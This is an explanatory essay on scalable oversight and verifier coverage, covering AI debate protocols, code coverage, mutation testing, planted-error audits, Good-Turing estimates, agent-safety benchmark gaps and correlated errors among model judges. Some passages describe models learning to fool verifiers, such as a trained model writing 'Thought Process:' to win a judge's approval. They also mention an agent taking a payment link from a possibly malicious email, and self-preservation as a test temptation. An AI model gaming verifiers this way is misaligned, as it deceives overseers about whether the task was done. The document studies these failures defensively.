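Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, require one debater, Alice, to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. The other debater, Bob, reads every step, even if there are 1,000, and points to a mistake. The judge checks only the step Bob points to.

The protocol also uses *cross-examination* to prevent Alice from adjusting earlier statements to fit later ones. Independent copies of a debater answer questions without seeing the rest of the debate, so their answers have to be consistent.

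The protocol guarantees that the honest side can win with a reasonable amount of computing, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. When human judgments are consistent, the number of judgments needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

People don't always agree, so another version asks Alice to predict their judgments. For example, Alice might exclude a study from a review of caffeine research and predict that three-quarters of people would consider the study flawed. If Bob objects, a sample of people judge the study, and Alice wins if her prediction is close enough.

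Small errors in such predictions can add up over a long argument. The guarantee therefore depends on a number *K*, defined so that if every human judgment shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most *K* points. The number of human judgments needed grows with *K*², so the method is efficient only when *K* is small.

The main drawback is that Alice must write out an argument that leaves nothing for the judge to fill in. For a large software change, this could mean explaining why every piece of the code works. For some conclusions, any such argument may be too long to write. The guarantee also holds only if the debaters can predict human judgments accurately and those judgments are right.

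### Estimating where the mistakes are

In *prover-estimator debate*, Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true, but he doesn't have to find the mistake. Alice then chooses a part and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that part. At the end, a person judges one small claim. If Alice named the direction of Bob's error correctly, she gains according to its size.

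Suppose the argument with 1,000 steps has ten parts, each with ten sections of ten steps. One step is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one, and it is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If Alice does the same in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point. Alice can't earn much, because she doesn't know where the mistake is either.

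But Bob could give the same estimates when every step is true. Alice could then show only that each estimate was slightly too low, and she would gain little from her sound argument. The protocol can't distinguish these two cases, so it rejects both.

An honest Alice therefore needs an argument that can survive some mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this *ρ-stability*. If each part of a ρ-stable argument is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. An argument that needs all ten of its parts has a ρ of 10. Suppose instead that Alice claims most of 99 studies support a drug, and 66 of them do. At least 17 of those 66, about a quarter, would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is about 4.

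The protocol gives two guarantees:

- An honest Alice can win against any Bob if she has a stable argument and knows whether each part is true.
- For any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who can win on average with comparable computing power, even if her argument is unstable.

The result holds only on average, so Alice could still get away with a false answer to a particular question. Bob's best strategy may also depend on Alice's, which could make training harder. A 2026 revision corrected an error in the original definition of stability that had affected the main theorem.

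The number of parts Alice can use is limited because the bound on Bob's computation grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts in each round. With ten parts, this factor is about a billion. The reward for honesty can also be small. On a scale from −1 to 1, an honest Alice is guaranteed only 1/ρ^(*d*+1) for an argument with *d* levels. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, that is 1/256.

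### Rejecting fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces Bob's estimates with a random check. Alice splits her claim into parts and states whether each is true. Bob calculates how easily mistakes in her answers could change the conclusion. If they could change it too easily, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a part at random and they repeat the process on that part, continuing until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly.

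Suppose Alice is wrong to claim that most of the 99 studies support the drug. She says that 66 do, but at most 49 really do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Even if Bob doesn't know which claims are false, he can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26%, of picking a false one.

If Alice says that only 50 studies support the drug, one false claim makes her conclusion wrong. Bob's chance of finding it could be as low as 2%, so her argument is too fragile. The argument with 1,000 steps fails for the same reason.

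The measure behind this rule is *fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ. Bob weights the parts so that any set of mistakes that would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. With 66 supporting studies, he gives each a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. He picks a part with probability proportional to its weight. If the mistakes would change the conclusion, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of finding one.

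With *d* levels, the chance of following a mistake all the way down is at least 1/ρ^*d*. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, that chance is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 debates would give a 95% chance of catching Alice at least once. Checking every claim at the lowest level would take 99³ checks, or nearly a million.

This protocol covers the same kind of stable arguments as prover-estimator debate, but with stronger guarantees. They apply to each question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that, within this framework, no protocol can use substantially fewer than ρ^*d* human judgments if asking questions is its only access to human judgment. Better rules for choosing which steps to check therefore can't solve the problem posed by the argument with 1,000 essential steps.

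The guarantee assumes that an honest Alice can find a stable argument and answer each part correctly, and that the final human judgment is right. It also assumes that people can easily tell whether the parts are enough to settle the original claim. If Alice's list leaves out 60 studies that found no benefit, most of the research doesn't support the drug, even if all 66 of her supporting studies are sound. Checking studies picked from her list would never reveal the missing ones, so someone has to compare the list with the published research.

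## How can one measure what a verifier fails to cover?

Measures of coverage compare what a verifier examines with a list of what it could have examined. The list may contain lines of code, planted errors, behaviours seen in random runs or situations an engineer thought of. Because this list can be incomplete, the measures have the same weakness as checks on Alice's list of studies.

### Lines and branches

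Structural coverage is the simplest measure for code. *Line coverage* is the share of a program's lines that the tests run. *Branch coverage* is the share of possible outcomes of its decisions, such as the true and false sides of each `if`. This ten-line function calculates a bus fare:

```
def fare(age, distance):
    price = 2
    if distance > 10:
        price = price + 3
    if age < 12:
        price = price / 2
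    if age >= 65:
        price = price - 1
    price = max(price, 1)
    return price
```

One test checks that a 30-year-old travelling 5 km pays a fare of 2. It runs seven of the ten lines and takes three of the six branches. Adding tests for an 8-year-old travelling 20 km (fare 2.50) and a 70-year-old travelling 20 km (fare 4) covers all ten lines and all six branches.

Running a line doesn't check its result. If the tests calculated the same three fares without checking them, coverage would still be 100%. The three tests for `largest` also run every line and cover both outcomes of its comparison, yet they miss the bug. Low coverage is a useful warning, since a line that no test runs could contain almost any mistake, but high coverage is weak evidence that the tests are good.

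### Rewarding test writers for coverage

In *CVeDRL*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write tests for programs known to be correct. At first, a test that the program passed earned a reward equal to its branch coverage. The model favoured typical inputs and neglected boundary cases. The researchers attribute this to the small extra reward for reaching the last few branches.

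They replaced the coverage *c* in the reward with (e^(α*c*) − 1)/(e^α − 1), where a larger α shifts more of the reward to high coverage. If α is 3, going from 80% to 100% coverage adds 0.47 to the reward instead of 0.20. On MBPP+, this change raised branch coverage from 89.8% to 96.8%.

The finished model reached 97.4% coverage, almost the same as the 97.1% reached by CodeRM, an earlier test writer. But 53% of CodeRM's tests expected the wrong output, compared with 16% of the finished model's, a difference that coverage doesn't measure.

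The new tests also helped to choose between programs, raising the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini's selected programs on MBPP+ from 71.3% to 76.9%. However, the reward never involves a faulty program, so a test that runs every branch and then checks something trivial can earn the full reward. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests have limited ability to tell whether a program is correct, and suggest adding mutated code.

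### Planting errors in a program

Mutation testing makes small changes to a program and checks whether any test fails as a result. Each altered program is a *mutant*, and the *mutation score* is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. The table shows ten mutants of `fare` and their results on the three tests.

| Original | Mutant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `price = 2` | `price = 3` | Rejected |
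| `distance > 10` | `distance < 10` | Rejected |
| `distance > 10` | `distance >= 10` | Accepted |
| `price + 3` | `price - 3` | Rejected |
| `age < 12` | `age <= 12` | Accepted |
| `price / 2` | `price * 2` | Rejected |
| `age >= 65` | `age > 65` | Accepted |
| `price - 1` | `price + 1` | Rejected |
| `max(price, 1)` | `min(price, 1)` | Rejected |
| `max(price, 1)` | `max(price, 0)` | Accepted |

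The score is 6 out of 10. The last mutant is an *equivalent mutant*, meaning it behaves exactly like the original, because no fare is ever below 1 at that point. No test could reject it. Leaving it out raises the score to 6 out of 9, or 67%.

The other three accepted mutants show that the tests do not check the boundary values. Adding tests for a distance of exactly 10 km and for ages 12 and 65 would raise the score to 9 out of 9. Tests that did not check the calculated fares would score zero, even with full coverage.

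A test suite can get a perfect mutation score and still miss an omission in the code. Suppose the bus company lets children under 5 travel free, but the programmer forgot this rule. Altering the existing lines doesn't produce a mutant that tests the rule, because no line implements it.

Mutation testing also takes a lot of computation. *FlyCatcher* (2026) used mutants to evaluate a bug-finding tool, but only on ZooKeeper, a system that coordinates other software. The evaluation took 48 hours on a 40-core machine and would have taken longer on the other systems in the study.

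Small edits may not resemble the mistakes that models make, such as misunderstanding the task. Zhang and colleagues get closer to these mistakes by having a language model write nearly correct programs, from which they generate tests. When they trained Qwen3-32B with these tests and gave partial credit for passing some of them, it scored 68.4% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, compared with 65.4% with the original tests. Without partial credit, it scored 67.8%, so most of the gain came from the tests.

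### Planting omissions and overclaims elsewhere

The same method can test other verifiers. A researcher starts with outputs known to be correct, damages copies of them in a known way, and gives the verifier both versions:

- detection rate = damaged outputs rejected / all damaged outputs
- false alarm rate = intact outputs rejected / all intact outputs

The false alarm rate matters because a verifier that rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%. The detection rate minus the false alarm rate shows how well the verifier separates damaged outputs from intact ones. Gupta and Joshi note that when a verifier's errors are random, they weaken the average training signal by multiplying it by this difference.

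Omissions and overclaims need separate detection rates. In Madiraju's experiment with worked solutions, the largest judge's detection rate exceeded its false alarm rate by only 2.7 percentage points for deleted steps, but by 27.3 points for invented facts. A single average would hide the judge's weakness on omissions. The Missing Labels and Extra Labels tests for neuron scores also measure the two separately, while selection error combines them in one figure.

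*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* used planted errors to test two verifiers for software agents:

| Benchmark | Planted error | Runs | Rejected | No confirmed harm | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Missing or wrong work | 168 | 168 | 0 | 0 |
| AppWorld | Unrequested change | 48 | 9 | 33 | 6 |
| WorkArena | Missing or wrong work | 93 | 84 | 9 | 0 |
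| WorkArena | Unrequested change | 36 | 0 | 0 | 36 |

The AppWorld verifier detected unrequested changes in 19% of all 48 runs, but in 60% after excluding the 33 runs in which repeating an action added no new record. Those 33 runs are probably like equivalent mutants. The nine WorkArena omissions were harmless because the field's default value was already correct.

The audit's author designed the errors after reading the verifiers' code, so the contrast between the two kinds of error partly reflects where the author looked. The errors still led to a useful repair to AppWorld's tests, a check on the number of new records. With this check, the tests rejected all six wrongly accepted runs and still accepted the six correct runs and 13 previously passing runs by real agents.

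*Auditing the Audit* (2026) points out that planting faults requires knowing which faults to plant. Its alternative is to record every failure during a real audit, which takes more work and reveals only the failures that happen to arise.

Researchers can also plant errors to test tools for inspecting models. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) describes AuditBench, which measures how well such tools uncover hidden behaviours. A tool that works well alone may be less useful when an AI agent operates it.

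### Estimating what random runs haven't shown

Researchers can use random runs to estimate the chance of unseen behaviour without listing possible errors. Suppose they run a program on 200 random inputs and sort the runs by behaviour, such as the path each takes through the code. If six runs each show a behaviour that appears in no other run, the *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next run will show a new behaviour is 6/200, or 3%.

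The reason is that six of the 200 runs, or 3%, each showed a behaviour that none of the other 199 did. About 3% of future runs should likewise show a behaviour not seen in these 200.

Ecologists use this rule to estimate the chance that the next animal they find will belong to an unseen species. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically generated inputs. After 12 hours of fuzzing an image library, 447 paths through the code had appeared only once in 63.6 million inputs, so the estimated discovery rate was 7 new paths per million inputs. After 24 hours, 95 paths had appeared only once in 124.8 million inputs, and the estimate fell to 0.8 per million.

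No input had crashed the program. Since a crash would count as a new behaviour, the estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input will crash the program.

A related formula estimates how many paths remain unseen. If *f*₁ paths have appeared once and *f*₂ have appeared twice, the estimate is about *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). After 24 hours, this gave 95²/(2 × 42), or about 107, which suggested that the fuzzer had found 98% of the paths. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found about 300 more, so the estimate was too low.

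*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests treating each mutant that the tests catch as a species. The formula then estimates how many mutants the tests could ever catch, without anyone identifying the equivalent ones.

These estimates cover only inputs that the fuzzer can generate, and they depend on what counts as a different behaviour. If a researcher records only whether `largest` returns a number or crashes, its wrong answer for [−3, −1, −2] does not count as a new behaviour. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) proposes a stricter measure for machine learning systems, which also counts situations that have appeared too few times to show that the system handles them reliably.

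With few runs, the estimate can also be far off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with 95% confidence, the error after *N* independent runs is at most 1/*N* + 2.42√(ln 80/*N*). For 200 runs, that limit is 36 percentage points, so if the estimate is 3%, the true figure could be as high as 39%. The error will usually be much smaller, but guaranteeing at most one point of error would take about 257,000 runs.

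### Deciding when to stop testing

Developers often check the estimate repeatedly and stop testing when it looks low enough, so they are likely to stop when it is low by chance. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, give an upper bound that remains valid however often developers check it.

The method works like a series of bets. Suppose a developer wants to rule out a 3% chance that the next session will show a new kind of failure. An imaginary gambler bets that the chance is lower. In the simplest version, each session without a new failure multiplies the gambler's money by 1.03, and each session with one multiplies it by 0.03. If the chance really is 3% or more, the gambler can't expect to profit, and the money has at most a 5% chance of ever growing twentyfold. If it does, the developer can rule out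 the 3% chance with 95% confidence.

If no new failures appear, this takes 102 sessions, close to the 100 that the 3/*n* rule gives. The full method combines bets of different sizes and starting times, partly because new failures become rarer as testing continues.

On real sessions with coding agents, the method's bounds were lower than those from a Good-Turing method corrected for repeated checking. Developers still have to test on tasks that match actual use, or correct for a known difference. They also have to decide what makes a failure new. Li and colleagues suggest, as one option, counting a failure as new if the existing fixes wouldn't have prevented it.

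### Why these estimates fail during training

The Good-Turing rule assumes that future runs resemble past ones, but training a model against a verifier changes what the model does. If a trick that fools the verifier appears in one answer in 10,000, there is a 98% chance that a sample of 200 answers won't include it. An estimate that the trick is rare would be correct before training, but training can make the trick common. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a judge tended to accept phrases that introduce reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

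If every output shows the same trick, an estimate based on behaviours seen only once falls to zero just as the model stops doing the task. Böhme's estimates still worked fairly well on a fuzzer that, like training, adapted to earlier results. But that fuzzer searched for new behaviour, while training concentrates on whatever earns a reward.

An audit before training has a similar limit. Zhang's static audit predicted many of the leaks in the code tests, but it used only programs from the untrained model. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false positives and false negatives on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. They cite a verifier that, in a test outside training, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

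### Searching for errors that a verifier accepts

Developers can search for a verifier's weaknesses before using it in training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* generates wrong outputs from templates for mathematics, code and calls to software tools, then runs each one through a loose verifier and a stricter one. When only the loose verifier accepts an output, a developer can look for the check it lacks.

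One loose mathematics verifier accepted any response whose first number was correct and passed 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 28. A check for contradictory answers caught none of those 28, but a tighter numerical tolerance caught them all. The author planted these bugs deliberately, so the figures show that the search can find such bugs but don't measure how common they are.

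In each of 100 trials, an automated search with access only to the rewards took at most four attempts to find a wrong answer that the verifier accepted. A model gets far more attempts during training.

The author also tested existing open-source tools. A mathematics checker called math-verify accepted 10 of 60 answers that counted as wrong under the study's strict rules for presenting a final answer. An alternative accepted none, but it could read only 76 of the 100 test answers, compared with 90 for math-verify. A third tool, which checks the format of data, rejected all 80 faulty tool calls, but only because it couldn't read any of them. A false positive rate of zero is therefore meaningful only if the verifier can read the outputs, and a test must include correct answers to show whether the verifier accepts them.

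Comparing two verifiers also can't reveal an error that both accept.

### Which safety cases does a benchmark leave out?

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, developed a way to look for gaps in benchmarks for the safety of AI agents. Their tool, SafeAudit, works in three stages:

1. A language model turns each unsafe case in the benchmark into a rule for preventing it. The researchers keep a small set of rules that together prevent all of the benchmark's cases.
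2. Another prompt lists sequences of actions that could go wrong, then turns them into new test cases with different users and circumstances.
3. The researchers add the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time, removing each new case once the agent handles it safely. The *uncovered rate* is the share of new cases that are still unsafe at the end.

In one remaining case, a user asked an agent to reply to an email about an invoice and use the payment link in that email. The agent replied to the right email but took the link from a different, possibly malicious email.

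With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, an email benchmark failed to cover 56.4% of 500 new cases. When the researchers simply asked a model to invent unsafe cases, the figure was 31.8%. The rate depends on how the cases were made, so it isn't the share of all possible dangers that the benchmark misses.

The rate also depends on the agent. On the same email benchmark, it was 45% for Qwen3-32B and 9.8% for GPT-5. A stronger agent may apply a rule to situations that the rule doesn't mention, while a weaker one may ignore a rule that does apply. Low rates are especially hard to interpret, because the model that judged safety was wrong about 8.5% of the time in an earlier test.

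As Chen and colleagues added more cases, the uncovered rate rose and then levelled off. They don't claim that their set of cases is complete, since the number of possible unsafe situations is unlimited. A plateau could also mean that the generator has stopped producing new kinds of cases.

### Who chooses what to cover?

Engineers who test autonomous vehicles use a more organised approach called *coverage-driven verification*. They choose dimensions such as weather, road type and the behaviour of other drivers, then generate scenarios that combine them. They track how often they have tested each combination and how often the vehicle failed, and use the results to decide what to test next.

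The Foretellix CTO Blog, by an engineer who helped introduce this method to autonomous vehicles, proposes using it for AI alignment. It gives these example figures:

| Temptation | Agent's role | Share of planned tests run | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Chief executive | 23% | 0.5% |
| Self-preservation | Assistant | 100% | 1.1% |
| Reputation | Researcher | 95% | 5.2% |

The chief executive has the lowest failure rate but also the fewest tests. Someone who saw only the failure rates might put more work into the researcher and overlook the shortage of tests for the chief executive.

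The blog suggests six dimensions, including the agent's role and the severity of the situation. If each had five possible values, there would be 15,625 combinations of all six but only 375 pairs of values. Engineers therefore often start by covering every pair and choose the other values at random. This can miss a failure that needs three particular values at once, since a random scenario has only a 1 in 125 chance of including them.

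More basically, a gap shows up only if someone has included the right dimension. Tests of `largest` could cover every combination of list length and order without including a list of only negative numbers. The blog recommends revising the dimensions as new failures appear, but this helps only after a failure or after someone has thought of a new possibility. People who didn't build the system may notice different dimensions, and records of actual use can reveal situations that nobody planned for.

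The blog's proposal is an argument by analogy, without experimental results. According to the blog, the method would probably work less well against an adversary. A model that looks for the worst case can make a rare combination common, so how often that combination appears in tests no longer indicates the risk.

### When does a second verifier help?

A second verifier helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first one's, as with the two checks for dangerous models. If two verifiers each accept 10% of wrong answers and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, about 6% of wrong answers pass both (0.1² + 0.56 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.06), compared with 1% if the errors were independent.

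A correlation that high is realistic. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured it among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when they judged which of two responses was better. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using models from different companies therefore didn't make their errors independent.

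A standard formula estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found *r* = 0.391 among nine models that judged how pairs of sentences were related. The panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

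The panel's majority vote was 72.0% accurate, about as accurate as its best single judge. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of this gap.

Mixing different kinds of model can reduce the overlap in their errors. Hossain and colleagues added five smaller open models to six leading ones, which raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the smaller models also made more errors, and the mixed panel's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies.

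Overlap also affects estimates of how many errors remain. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 bugs, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's bugs. If they worked independently, the second probably found about half of all the bugs, which suggests a total of 30. Together they found 25, so about five remain. But if both reviewers mostly notice the easy bugs, their lists will overlap more and this estimate will be too low.

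The most direct way to test a second verifier is to plant errors, keep only those the first verifier accepts, and count how many of them the second rejects. A second verifier that catches 80% of all planted errors adds no coverage if the first already catches those same errors.
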